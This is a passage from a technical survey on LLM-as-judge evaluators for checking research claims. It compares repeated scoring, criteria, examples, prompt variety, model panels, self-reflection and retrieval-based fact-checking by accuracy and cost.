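| Model | 1 score per reply | 2 scores | 3 scores | 5 scores | 8 scores | Gain from 1 to 8 |
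|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 71.7 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 | 9.8 |
| Mini | 64.8 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 14.4 |
| Nano | 52.3 | 60.8 | 65.4 | 69.6 | 71.4 | 19.1 |

Eight scores from nano roughly match one score from the full model, at 40% of the cost. Mini with eight scores and a criterion matches the full model with eight scores at about a quarter of the cost. Lail and Markham attribute the smaller models' larger gains to their lower starting accuracy, which leaves more errors to fix. The smaller models may also have tied more often, but the paper gives tie rates only for the full model.

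Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model at the time, had the best overall result, 85.8%, with eight scores and a criterion. This set-up cost roughly a quarter as much as the best one that used a full-size model.

GPT-5.4 with eight scores and a criterion scored higher than Haiku 4.5 on factuality, the category closest to checking research claims (89.1% against 86.1%). Haiku led overall because it was much better on formatting instructions (68.1% against 48.8%) and maths (89.6% against 79.2%). With 475 factuality items, the 3-point difference could be chance, and paying four times as much for it would be hard to justify without a test on one's own claims.

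Prices now favour this approach more than they did in the experiment, where mini cost about a third as much as the full model. At the prices and token counts in the first cost table, eight separate plain verdicts per claim from Haiku 5.5 cost $1.80 per 1,000 claims, a tenth of the price of one plain verdict per claim from Fable 5.2. Nobody has repeated the experiment on that pair, and both models reason by default, so averaging may have less noise to remove.

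### One sentence of criteria

The standard prompt asks the judge to consider general qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity. Lail and Markham added one sentence for each category. The maths sentence, for example, tells the judge to focus on whether the reasoning is valid, the steps are correct and the final answer is accurate. They fixed the wording before collecting any data, so they could not tune it to the results.

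On GPT-5.4, the sentence added 3.0 points with one score per reply and 2.1 points with eight, and used a few extra input tokens. Most of the single-score gain came from maths, which rose by 12 points, and safety, which rose by 3.3. Factuality rose by 1.5 points, well within the margin of error. The safety sentence partly reveals the answer by favouring replies that refuse harmful requests, a weakness it shares with the rubrics in the Qwen3 experiment.

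The paper says that its gains carry over between providers, but the evidence for criteria is weak. With eight scores, the criterion sentence added 0.7 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.0 on Haiku 4.5, and both gains could be noise. On maths it lowered Sonnet's accuracy from 89.0% to 75.3%, a fall too large to dismiss even with only 183 items. It had helped GPT-5.4. A criterion is cheap enough to try on any evaluator, but it needs testing on the model that will use it.

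### One scored example

Lail and Markham also tried to make the judge's scoring more consistent by showing it a reply to a different prompt, along with the score GPT-5.4 had given that reply earlier. The score is the model's own and nobody has checked it, unlike the score in an ordinary worked example.

With one score per reply, showing the judge an example of a wrong reply raised accuracy by 2.1 points, and showing it a right one raised accuracy by 0.7. An example from another category also added 0.7, which suggests that the benefit came from anchoring the scale rather than teaching the judge about the subject. With eight scores, accuracy for the four versions was between 81.0% and 81.7%, compared with 81.5% without an example. Averaging had already removed the noise the anchor was meant to reduce. Combining a criterion, an example and scores from both mini and the full model reached 82.6%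 at 6.8 times the baseline cost, slightly worse than the criterion and eight scores alone.

### Why escalation failed

The spread of a small model's repeated scores is a weak basis for saving money by running that model on everything and the large one only on uncertain cases. Lail and Markham measured uncertainty by the spread of mini's eight scores, which predicted errors with an AUC of 0.60. This means that a randomly chosen wrong verdict had a wider spread than a randomly chosen right one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless signal. The signal is weak because a model can be consistently wrong. If a judge gives a bad reply a 9 on all eight calls, the spread is zero.

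The four-way format added to the problem because the method escalated single replies, and changing one or two of four scores seldom changes which is highest. One version varied the number of full-model calls with the spread, up to an average of two per reply. It reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while mini alone reached 79.2% at 1.2 times. Another version blended the two models' scores and reached 83.2% on the data used to tune it, but only 80.2% on new items, below the full model's 81.5%.

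Escalation could also gain little here, because the full model was only 2.3 points better than mini when both used eight scores. This result doesn't rule out better signals. The RACER router, which reads the texts, saved about half the cost of reasoning in its clearest test.

### Different prompts instead of repeated ones

Averaging removes random error but leaves any mistake that the model makes every time. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tried to remove some of those mistakes by varying the prompt. They compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters on AI-written proofs, graded by human experts, for olympiad-level problems.

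Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. The small models were therefore at most about 11 points behind. The gap in consistency was larger, with the small models up to 25 points less likely to give the same verdict all three times they judged a proof.

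Nearly all the accuracy gap came from false acceptances. On average, the small models' rate of passing flawed proofs was 13.3 points higher, while the rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. In the two typical failures Naik and colleagues describe, the judge either repeated the proof's faulty step and endorsed it, or supplied a missing argument itself and marked the proof complete.

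A stricter prompt alone does not solve this. A prompt that demanded step-by-step checking cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, because the model rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore used a coding agent, Claude Code, to search for a set of prompts that work together. The final set takes 12 calls, five of which use the same general grading prompt. The other seven each use a different prompt. For example, one checks whether every theorem's conditions hold, and another checks whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asked. The evaluator accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable.

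On one of the three datasets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above that of the frontier models, and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The search had used only GPT-OSS-120B, so the prompts were not tailored to the Qwen model. On the largest dataset, however, GPT-OSS-120B with the full set still accepted 14% of flawed proofs, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort but well above the 5% for GPT-5.2 at high effort.

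Using different prompts mattered more than the number of calls. Running the best single prompt 12 times gave lower accuracy and consistency than using different prompts, even though the researchers chose the most favourable voting threshold afterwards. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as the original prompt. A user checking research claims could copy the method with separate prompts for the statistics, the wording of the conclusion and whether the claim matches its source, though nobody has tested that set.

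Replacing one frontier-model verdict with twelve calls to a smaller model saves money only if each call costs less than a twelfth as much as the verdict. The current price gap between Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 is large enough for this if their outputs are similar in length.

### Panels of different models

Asking several models also adds variety. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) compared a jury of five large open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, with a jury of five small ones of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each jury decided by majority vote whether AI agents' answers to science and maths tasks met expert-written criteria.

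The small jury cost $0.0019 per criterion, 97% less than the large jury's $0.064. The juries reached the same decision on 76% to 90% of criteria, depending on which agent had written the answers. The small models also disagreed more among themselves, splitting three to two on 31% of criteria, compared with 9% for the large models.

Many of these differences disappeared in the total scores. The two juries gave the same score on between 70% and 87% of tasks, and both ranked the four agents in the same order by average score. But the small jury gave Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers an average of 37.3%, while the large jury gave them 49.6%. For research claims, the relevant figure is the disagreement on single criteria, because each verdict matters separately. Looram and colleagues collected no human labels, so the study cannot show which jury was right more often.

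Adding models helps less than the head count suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to checking a claim against a source. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converted the overlap in errors into a number of independent votes:

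effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

The panel scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% on three datasets, and the best single judge scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. On the first dataset, even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli used the gold labels to identify the best judge, which was a different model on the first dataset than on the second. A user without labelled claims would not know which judge to pick.

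Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges were still worth only about two votes by the same measure. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), averaging five judges reduced the noise but moved the result towards what the models had in common, even where that differed from human ratings.

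### Worked examples in larger and reasoning judges

Seven worked examples added 4.5 points to the 4B Qwen3 judge. Larger judges do not reliably gain as much. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave two to four examples to 13 judges, from a 3-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges classified requests, or in one dataset replies, as safe or unsafe. Average F1 changed as follows:

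| Examples in the prompt | Multilingual requests | Requests with new slang or events | Replies to unsafe requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Correctly labelled | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Wrongly labelled | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

On the first two datasets, incorrectly labeled examples worked almost as well as correctly labeled ones, so the judges were evidently not learning the boundary between the labels. The large drop in the last column came from a few of the weaker judges. Explaining the unfamiliar term or event in the prompt helped more, adding 0.06 to F1 on requests with new slang or events. Alloula and colleagues told the judges to answer without explanation, so the results are weak evidence about judges that reason at length.

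*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of tasks. It replaced one of three human annotators with a model and counted a pass if agreement within the group did not fall by more than a small margin. When examples were added to the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 13 passes to 16 on 20 datasets, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from seven to five on 17 datasets, and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra stayed at seven. Across all 18 models, the pass rate was 37.3% with a plain prompt, 35.3% with examples and 41.3% with a majority vote over three different prompts. The test measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about a research claim, but the advantage of varied prompts matches the result on proofs.

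The most favourable results for examples come from Es of Ragas, a vendor of evaluation software. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Es had nine models mark about 200 answers as pass or fail against an expert's notes. A fixed set of examples raised F1 from 87.4 to 95.8 for the reasoning model o3-mini and from 86.0 to 94.3 for Claude Opus 4. It lowered F1 from 84.5 to 79.8 for GPT-4o-mini and from 89.5 to 80.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The post omits margins of error and the number of examples in the prompt. Its pattern of gains for large models and losses for small ones also conflicts with the Qwen3 results, where examples helped a much smaller judge.

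The form of the examples may explain some of these conflicts. *MedUPS* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, found that five examples showing only the answer lowered accuracy for every open model and both frontier variants tested. The loss was largest for the models that reasoned most, probably because the examples encouraged short answers. Diagnosis is a different task from judging, but Ariel and colleagues saw the same effect in maths. Anyone adding examples to a reasoning judge should therefore check both whether its verdicts improve and whether its output gets shorter.

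## Asking the evaluator to check its own verdict

In reflection, each verdict builds on the one before, whereas repeated sampling collects independent verdicts. The model first gives a verdict on the claim. The user then sends back the claim, the source and the verdict, and asks for a critique. In the last call, the model receives all of this plus the critique and gives a final verdict. Some versions combine the critique and revision in one call, as in the first cost table, and others repeat the process several times.

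The model rereads the material in every call. With the token counts from that table and a 300-token critique, the three calls cost $0.84 per 1,000 verdicts on Haiku 5.5 and $67.20 on Fable 5.2, or 3.7 times as much as plain verdicts. Caching reduces the cost for long sources. In five one-call rounds of reflection on a 125,000-token paper, the model reads the paper six times, and the input costs $6.00 on Fable 5.2 at full price or about $1.38 with caching.

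### When a second look pays

Let a be the accuracy of the first verdicts, c the share of wrong verdicts that reflection corrects, and s the share of right verdicts that it spoils. Accuracy after reflection is:

a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

Reflection therefore helps only if:

(1 − a) × c > a × s, or equivalently c / s > a / (1 − a)

An evaluator with 80% accuracy gets 800 of 1,000 claims right and 200 wrong. If reflection corrects 20% of the wrong verdicts and spoils 5% of the right ones, it gains 40 and loses 40, so accuracy stays the same. For reflection to raise accuracy, the correction rate must be more than four times the spoiling rate. This threshold rises with the evaluator's accuracy, to nine times at 90% and 19 times at 95%.

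If reflection corrected 30% of the wrong verdicts instead, the net gain would be 20 correct verdicts per 1,000 claims. At the prices above, each would cost about 3 cents on Haiku 5.5 and $2.46 on Fable 5.2.

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), a paper on training models to reflect, reports that earlier research found reflection works best when initial accuracy is low, questions are hard and outside verification is available. The formula explains why low accuracy helps. Outside verification helps by showing which verdicts need another look.

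### The AI Scientist's paper reviewer

The best-known evaluator with a reflection loop is the reviewer that Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) built for *The AI Scientist* to grade machine-learning papers written by their AI system. It used GPT-4o, a frontier model at the time, and followed the review guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The full version combined five rounds of reflection, one example review, five sampled reviews and a final model call that merged the sampled reviews.

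The researchers tested it on 500 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR, using the real accept or reject decisions as gold labels. It matched 70% of the decisions, while rejecting every paper would have matched 59%. Reflection raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and the example review added another 2. Sampling five reviews made the results less variable but did not noticeably improve accuracy, which fits the small gain from voting when the Qwen3 judge gave direct verdicts.

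A two-point gain is weak evidence that reflection helps, since the 95% confidence interval on the reviewer's accuracy was ±3 points. The conditions also favoured reflection, because at an accuracy of about 68%, it breaks even if the share of wrong verdicts it corrects is only about twice the share of right verdicts it spoils.

The reviewer was 70% accurate, but it rejected 76% of the papers that the conference had accepted, while its false acceptance rate was only 4%. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried accepting every paper that scored at least 6. This cut false rejections to 39% but raised false acceptances to 31%, and accuracy fell to 66%.

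Each review cost $0.25 to $0.50. If that covers only one sampled review, a final decision cost $1.25 to $2.50, plus the cost of the merging call. Reflection probably accounted for much of the cost, because each round sends the paper to the model again.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the reviewer that uses o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. This version keeps the five reviews and the merging call, but its published description includes no reflection step. Its balanced accuracy was 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. The 2024 reviewer reached 65% with the score threshold. Because the model and the test papers both changed, the comparison cannot show whether dropping reflection mattered. The new reviewer also errs in the other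 direction, accepting 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference rejected.

### Reflecting compared with answering again

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes became less accurate when they tried. Newer models show much the same pattern.

A fair test compares reflection with simply answering the question again, because a second attempt changes some answers anyway. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, ran this comparison ten times on each of five models. One task had 709 maths items, and the model had to pick which of four explanations matched a given answer. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

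| Model | Answering again | Reflecting |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 95.7 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.7 | 76.2 |
| Mistral Large | 73.8 | 74.2 |

Only Claude's 2-point loss was statistically significant. In a smaller test of two newer models, reflection lowered accuracy from 96.8% on the first answer to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini, and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2. In Tao and colleagues' results, reflection significantly beat answering again only once, by 1.8 points for Claude on questions about the order of events, though they write that it never did.

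The models had some ability to spot their errors. On the maths items, they revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. But given their first-answer accuracy, the ratio they needed to break even ranged from 3 for Mistral Large to 18 for DeepSeek-R1. Revising a wrong answer also helps only if the new answer is right, and with four options it may be wrong again.

To separate finding an error from fixing it, Tao and colleagues told the models whether each first answer was right. DeepSeek-R1 then corrected 41% of its wrong answers, GPT-4o 33%, and Llama and Mistral about 17%. Picking at random from the other three options would have corrected 33%. An evaluator that can only answer "supported" or "refuted" has no trouble fixing a known error, because if one verdict is wrong, the other is right. It only has to detect the error, but it has little basis for doing so without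 new information.

Reflection reduced accuracy more when the models gave scores. When guessing a film review's rating from 1 to 10, all five models had 8% to 29% higher squared error with reflection than when they rated the review again. Reflection may also hurt evaluators that score replies out of ten, although a film rating is more subjective than a factual verdict.

Part of the accuracy loss came from the prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with an earlier rating. When the researchers told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and lost less accuracy, but still lost some. In tests with up to five passes on the maths items, any gain came mostly from the first revision.

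### Direct tests on evaluators

Few researchers have tested reflection on evaluators rather than on models answering questions. The most direct test is in Biskupski and Kleber's *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026). Their evaluators judged 534 items, mostly on whether a model's reply was harmful, but sometimes on whether it was true according to a reference answer. Each evaluator then received the task and its own first output, and was told to correct any errors in the explanation or verdict.

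Asking the evaluator to check its own verdict worsened results for nearly every combination of the six models and three prompts tested. The largest losses were in two of the smallest models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma2 9B. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost about 0.01 in F1. Qwen2.5 7B also produced more verdicts in an unusable format, because the second prompt was longer and more complicated.

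GPT-4o started with an F1 of up to 0.96, so it had few errors to correct. The test is therefore more informative about easy judgments than about disputed research claims. One person wrote all the gold labels, and none of the six models was a dedicated reasoning model. No comparable test of a current frontier evaluator seems to exist. The closest evidence is the small loss that Tao and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 on matching explanations to answers.

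### The same budget spent on fresh answers

Even when reflection raises accuracy, another method might raise it more for the same budget. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared methods at equal budgets of up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Repeated sampling generated 20 separate answers and took a vote. Reflexion, a reflection method, generated up to ten answers with nine critiques in between. In a third method, six copies of the model debated for three rounds.

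Across five sets of maths, common-sense and reading questions, repeated sampling did best on four and roughly tied on the fifth. Reflexion was consistently the worst of the three methods. The models were mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date, but the comparison shows why a gain from reflection means little unless the baseline uses the same amount of compute.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that when each answer depends on earlier ones, the answers become more alike, and an early mistake can carry into later ones. In the debates, they found that the variety of answers fell with every round. Independent answers stay varied, but a vote over them helps only on questions that the model gets right more often than not. On other questions, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win.

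*Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026) reports a similar ranking for small models without built-in reasoning. Voting over six sampled answers raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points, while reflection (a critique and revision) raised it from 47.2% to 50.6%. Reflection took about three calls, while voting took six plus the vote itself. The models answered general science, maths and coding questions instead of making judgments. Because more than half of the answers were wrong before reflection, it could raise accuracy even if it corrected wrong answers at a slightly lower rate than it spoiled right ones.

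### How a challenge alone changes an answer

A request to check an answer can also work as a hint that the answer is wrong. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured how much such pressure affects a model's answers. They took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and challenged one model with the other's answer. They selected the cases so that the challenged model's first answer was right about half the time. Whenever it was wrong, the challenge contained the right answer.

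The table shows averages for eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. The last column gives the break-even accuracy calculated from the formula. If a model's first answers are more accurate than this, the challenge lowers its accuracy.

| Challenge | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Other answer, neutral wording | 31.7% | 16.4% | 66% |
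| Other answer with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 59% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is …" | 64.5% | 42.5% | 60% |
| "The answer should be …" | 92.9% | 75.7% | 55% |
| Both answers side by side, no conversation | 55.7% | 31.1% | 64% |

An assertion with no argument made models abandon three quarters of their right answers. Under every challenge, models abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, but seldom by enough to raise accuracy. A model that is 80% accurate has four right answers for every wrong one, so for a net gain it must correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right ones. Only one of the 56 combinations of model and challenge achieved that. DeepSeek V3, given a neutrally worded alternative, corrected 13.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 3.0% of its right ones.

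These questions were harder than average because another model had disagreed on each of them, so the rates may not apply to ordinary claims. The rates also may not apply to self-reflection, where nobody supplies a rival answer. But *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that models performed worse after being challenged, even when the challenge offered no alternative.

In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, where half the first answers were right, the side-by-side comparison gave the largest net gain. A user with two conflicting verdicts is therefore better off showing both to the model in a new session than presenting one as an objection to the other.

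### Splitting the work instead of repeating it

Extra calls can be more useful when each handles a different task. Javaji, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025) on full machine-learning papers, using a benchmark called CLAIM-BENCH. Six models, from the 8-billion-parameter Ministral to GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to find each paper's claims, link them to the evidence and assess whether the evidence justified them.

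The single-pass method used one prompt for the claims, evidence and conclusions. The three-pass method used one prompt for the claims, a second for the evidence for all of them, and a third for the conclusions. The claim-by-claim method made separate evidence and conclusion calls for every claim. The three-pass and claim-by-claim methods both found more of the evidence than the single-pass method, and their recall fell less as papers got longer.

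This differs from reflection because the model never reconsiders an answer, so a critique can't turn a right verdict into a wrong one. Each call covers a narrower question, so the model can focus on one claim and the passages relevant to it. Errors can still carry forward, because later calls never check a claim that the first call missed.

Claude produced 174 links between claims and evidence with three passes and 639 when it worked claim by claim. The benchmark contains just over 300 such pairs, so many of the 639 were probably spurious. Even in each model's best set-up, only 25% to 42% of the evidence passages it chose matched those the human annotators had marked. The annotators' agreement with each other on evidence was only fair (kappa of 0.30), so some apparent errors may be defensible.

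The claim-by-claim method took GPT-4 about 500 seconds, compared with under 200 for a single pass. It also requires one reading of the paper to list the claims and two more for each claim, or 41 readings for a paper with 20 claims. On Fable 5.2, the input for 41 readings of a 125,000-token paper costs $41 at full price and about $2.25 with caching. The three-pass method requires only two readings, because its last call works from the extracted claims and evidence.

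## Political claims with reasoning, web search and curated evidence

Retrieval gives an evaluator new facts, which it can't get by rereading its own verdict. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared retrieval of curated evidence with reasoning and web search on the same set of claims.

The claims came from PolitiFact, a US website whose journalists grade political statements as true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or "pants on fire" (false and ridiculous). Fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, all from 2024 or early 2025, had to reproduce the journalists' grades on 6,137 claims, with the option of answering "not enough information".

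Each model judged every claim with and without a curated database. Without the database, the model saw the claim and the speaker's name, and the search-enabled models could also use the web. To build the database, DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one-paragraph summaries of about 24,000 PolitiFact articles. A small program then compared each claim with the summaries by meaning and put the closest three, six or nine in the prompt. The closest six included the summary of the article about that claim 98% of the time.

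The table gives macro F1 over the six grades. Guessing at random would score about 0.16.

| Model | Unaided | With web search | With six summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | – | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | – | 0.90 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 |
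| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.25 | – | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.25 | – | 0.80 |

The unaided scores are low partly because calling a false claim "mostly false" counts as a complete error. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on a similar set of PolitiFact claims. Its unaided score was 0.31 on a scale with five grades, 0.52 with three and 0.72 with two.

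### Reasoning and web search

DeVerna and colleagues compared each reasoning model with a standard model from the same company. DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.06 over DeepSeek-V3, o1 gained 0.12 over GPT-4o, o3-mini gained 0.01 over GPT-4o, and Gemini's thinking model lost 0.03. They report an average gain of 0.06, but this excludes the Gemini loss, which lowers the average to 0.04. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning because each pair consists of different models, and in o3-mini's case a small model is compared with a large one.

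o1 was 42% accurate, compared with 27% for GPT-4o, a larger improvement than the "minimal" benefits of reasoning that DeVerna and colleagues describe. Still, none of these gains is close to those from thinking on maths and code in the Qwen3 experiments, probably because political claims depend more on knowing facts than on deriving an answer.

Web search had a much larger effect on the OpenAI models, adding 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini. The Gemini models did slightly worse with search, but they included a link in at most 14 of their 6,137 replies, so it is unclear whether they searched badly or hardly searched at all.

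### The summaries contained the answer

For standard models, the summaries added 0.26 (Llama 3B) to 0.66 (GPT-4o mini), averaged over the three database settings. These are the largest gains from any add-on discussed so far, but they are very weak evidence of how well a model can judge a new claim, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. With six summaries, the prompt included the gold label for 98% of claims, and the model only had to find the right summary and copy its last few words.

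DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is access to the right information, not how they reason over it. The experiment can't show this, because a model with the answer in its prompt has almost nothing to reason about. All the test claims came from PolitiFact's archive, so an ordinary text search of that archive would have returned the right grade every time.

The copying explains why such different models scored nearly the same. With six summaries, the gain was 0.24 for the 3B Llama model, 0.49 for the 11B and 0.64 for the 90B. DeVerna and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models make better use of good evidence. But because the models were copying, the small one may simply have been worse at picking one labelled summary out of six. Outside the Llama family, size made little difference. GPT-4o mini was within 0.01 of GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.0 Pro did worse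 than the cheaper Flash Lite.

Even with the answer supplied, GPT-4o was right on only 86% of claims. It was nearly always right when it gave a grade (precision was 0.97), so most of its misses must have been answers of "not enough information". But when the database failed to return the right article, the models often gave a grade anyway. An evaluator of research claims will often lack the evidence it needs, and it has to detect when it does.

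The web-search scores have the same problem, since much of the gain from search probably came from looking up the published verdict. Without the summaries, 46% of GPT-4o's search replies and 44% of GPT-4o mini's linked directly to PolitiFact's article on the claim. Among GPT-4o replies with any link, the share was 72%.

Adding web search to the summaries was mostly not worth the cost. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.90 with the summaries alone to 0.92 with both, while GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

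### The same articles without the verdict

Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, measured how much such hints help. Their annotators went through PolitiFact articles on 2,982 claims and deleted the verdicts and the journalists' commentary, such as "but this photo doesn't show it". This removed about 18% of the text and left the facts. Three small models then graded the claims on a five-point scale, in which "false" includes "pants on fire". Macro F1 was:

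| Model | Full article | Facts only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The average fell from 0.48 to 0.22, barely better than guessing. The model that scored highest with the full articles scored lowest without the hints, so leaked answers can also make a benchmark rank evaluators in the wrong order.

The remaining facts were usually enough for people to judge the claims. On 200 of the filtered cases, the three annotators and PolitiFact agreed substantially, with a kappa of 0.71. However, the annotators may have remembered some verdicts from the cleaning.

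Larger models do better with the facts alone, but not nearly as well as DeVerna's models did with the verdicts. In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences that stated the verdict from 13,106 PolitiFact articles and extracted three versions of the evidence: the sentences with links to sources, those same sentences rewritten to make sense on their own, and the main facts a model picked out from the whole article. Six open models of 8 to 235 billion parameters graded each claim from the evidence in its own article.

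With five grades, macro F1 ranged from 0.21 to 0.42. Llama 3.3 70B got the highest score when it was given the facts a model had picked out. That score is half the 0.84 that Llama 3.2 90B reached with the verdict in the prompt, even though five grades are easier than six. It is about 0.1 above the 0.31 that Llama 3.3 70B scored with no evidence in the 2025 study. The claims and prompts differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that good evidence helps far less than the DeVerna experiment implies.

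The wording of the evidence also mattered. The same Llama model scored 0.28 with the original linked sentences and 0.35 after they were rewritten, mostly by replacing words like "he" and "the bill" with names. An evidence database for an evaluator should therefore store passages that can be understood on their own.

### Open web search without the fact-checkers

Web search is also much less useful when it can't find a fact-check. Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) gave Llama models up to ten search results for each of 17,856 PolitiFact claims, excluding well-known fact-checking sites and any result that mentioned words like "debunk". On a five-grade scale, search raised macro F1 by only 0.02 to 0.04. The models saw short snippets instead of full pages, which may have limited the gain.

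The paper's F1 scores do not support its conclusion that larger models benefited most from the evidence, as DeVerna and colleagues found. With five grades, the evidence raised F1 by 0.043 for the 3B model and 0.037 for the best 70B model. With three grades, the 3B model gained 0.068 and the 70B models less than 0.03.

Blocking fact-checkers doesn't remove every hint. One claim in the study came from a June 2017 newspaper editorial, and the search returned a later report that the newspaper had published a correction. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured the effect of such later evidence on AVeriTeC, a set of real claims with web evidence. They dated the pages and gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model either all the evidence or only the pages that existed when the claim was made. Accuracy was 84.4% with all the evidence and 78.2% with only the earlier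 pages. They attribute about half of the gap to hindsight and the rest to the date limit leaving many claims with little or no evidence.

A model can also judge a claim by remembering what happened. When Lu and Setiawan tested the model without evidence, replacing the names in each claim with placeholders reduced the share of true claims it recognised from 42% to 13%. A model too old to know the outcomes did not show this drop. The test probably overstates the role of memory, because removing names can also make a claim impossible to check, such as one that an unnamed country has developed a vaccine. Even so, a good unaided score on old claims does not guarantee a good score on claims made after the model's training.

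Benchmark designers can reduce these leaks. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) describes a collection that excludes over 150 fact-checking sites and limits each search to pages from before the claim. Lu and Setiawan found that only 4.1% of its evidence was dated after the claim, and that this later evidence had a negligible effect on accuracy.

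### Whether access or judgment is the bottleneck

Results are mixed when the evidence excludes verdicts. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when evidence chosen by people replaced documents found by a simple word-matching search. In one comparison, a frontier model did worse with the retrieved documents than with the claim alone. Both results support DeVerna's view that access to the right information matters a great deal.

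However, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system that retrieved the complete reference evidence for 226 of 228 claims and still made 62 errors, 56 of them with all the evidence in the prompt. With a less complete collection of documents, the evidence was missing from the collection in 37 errors, present but not retrieved in 28, and fully retrieved in 20. Better retrieval therefore helps until the evidence is reliably in the prompt, and after that, most errors are failures of judgment.

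### Newer models

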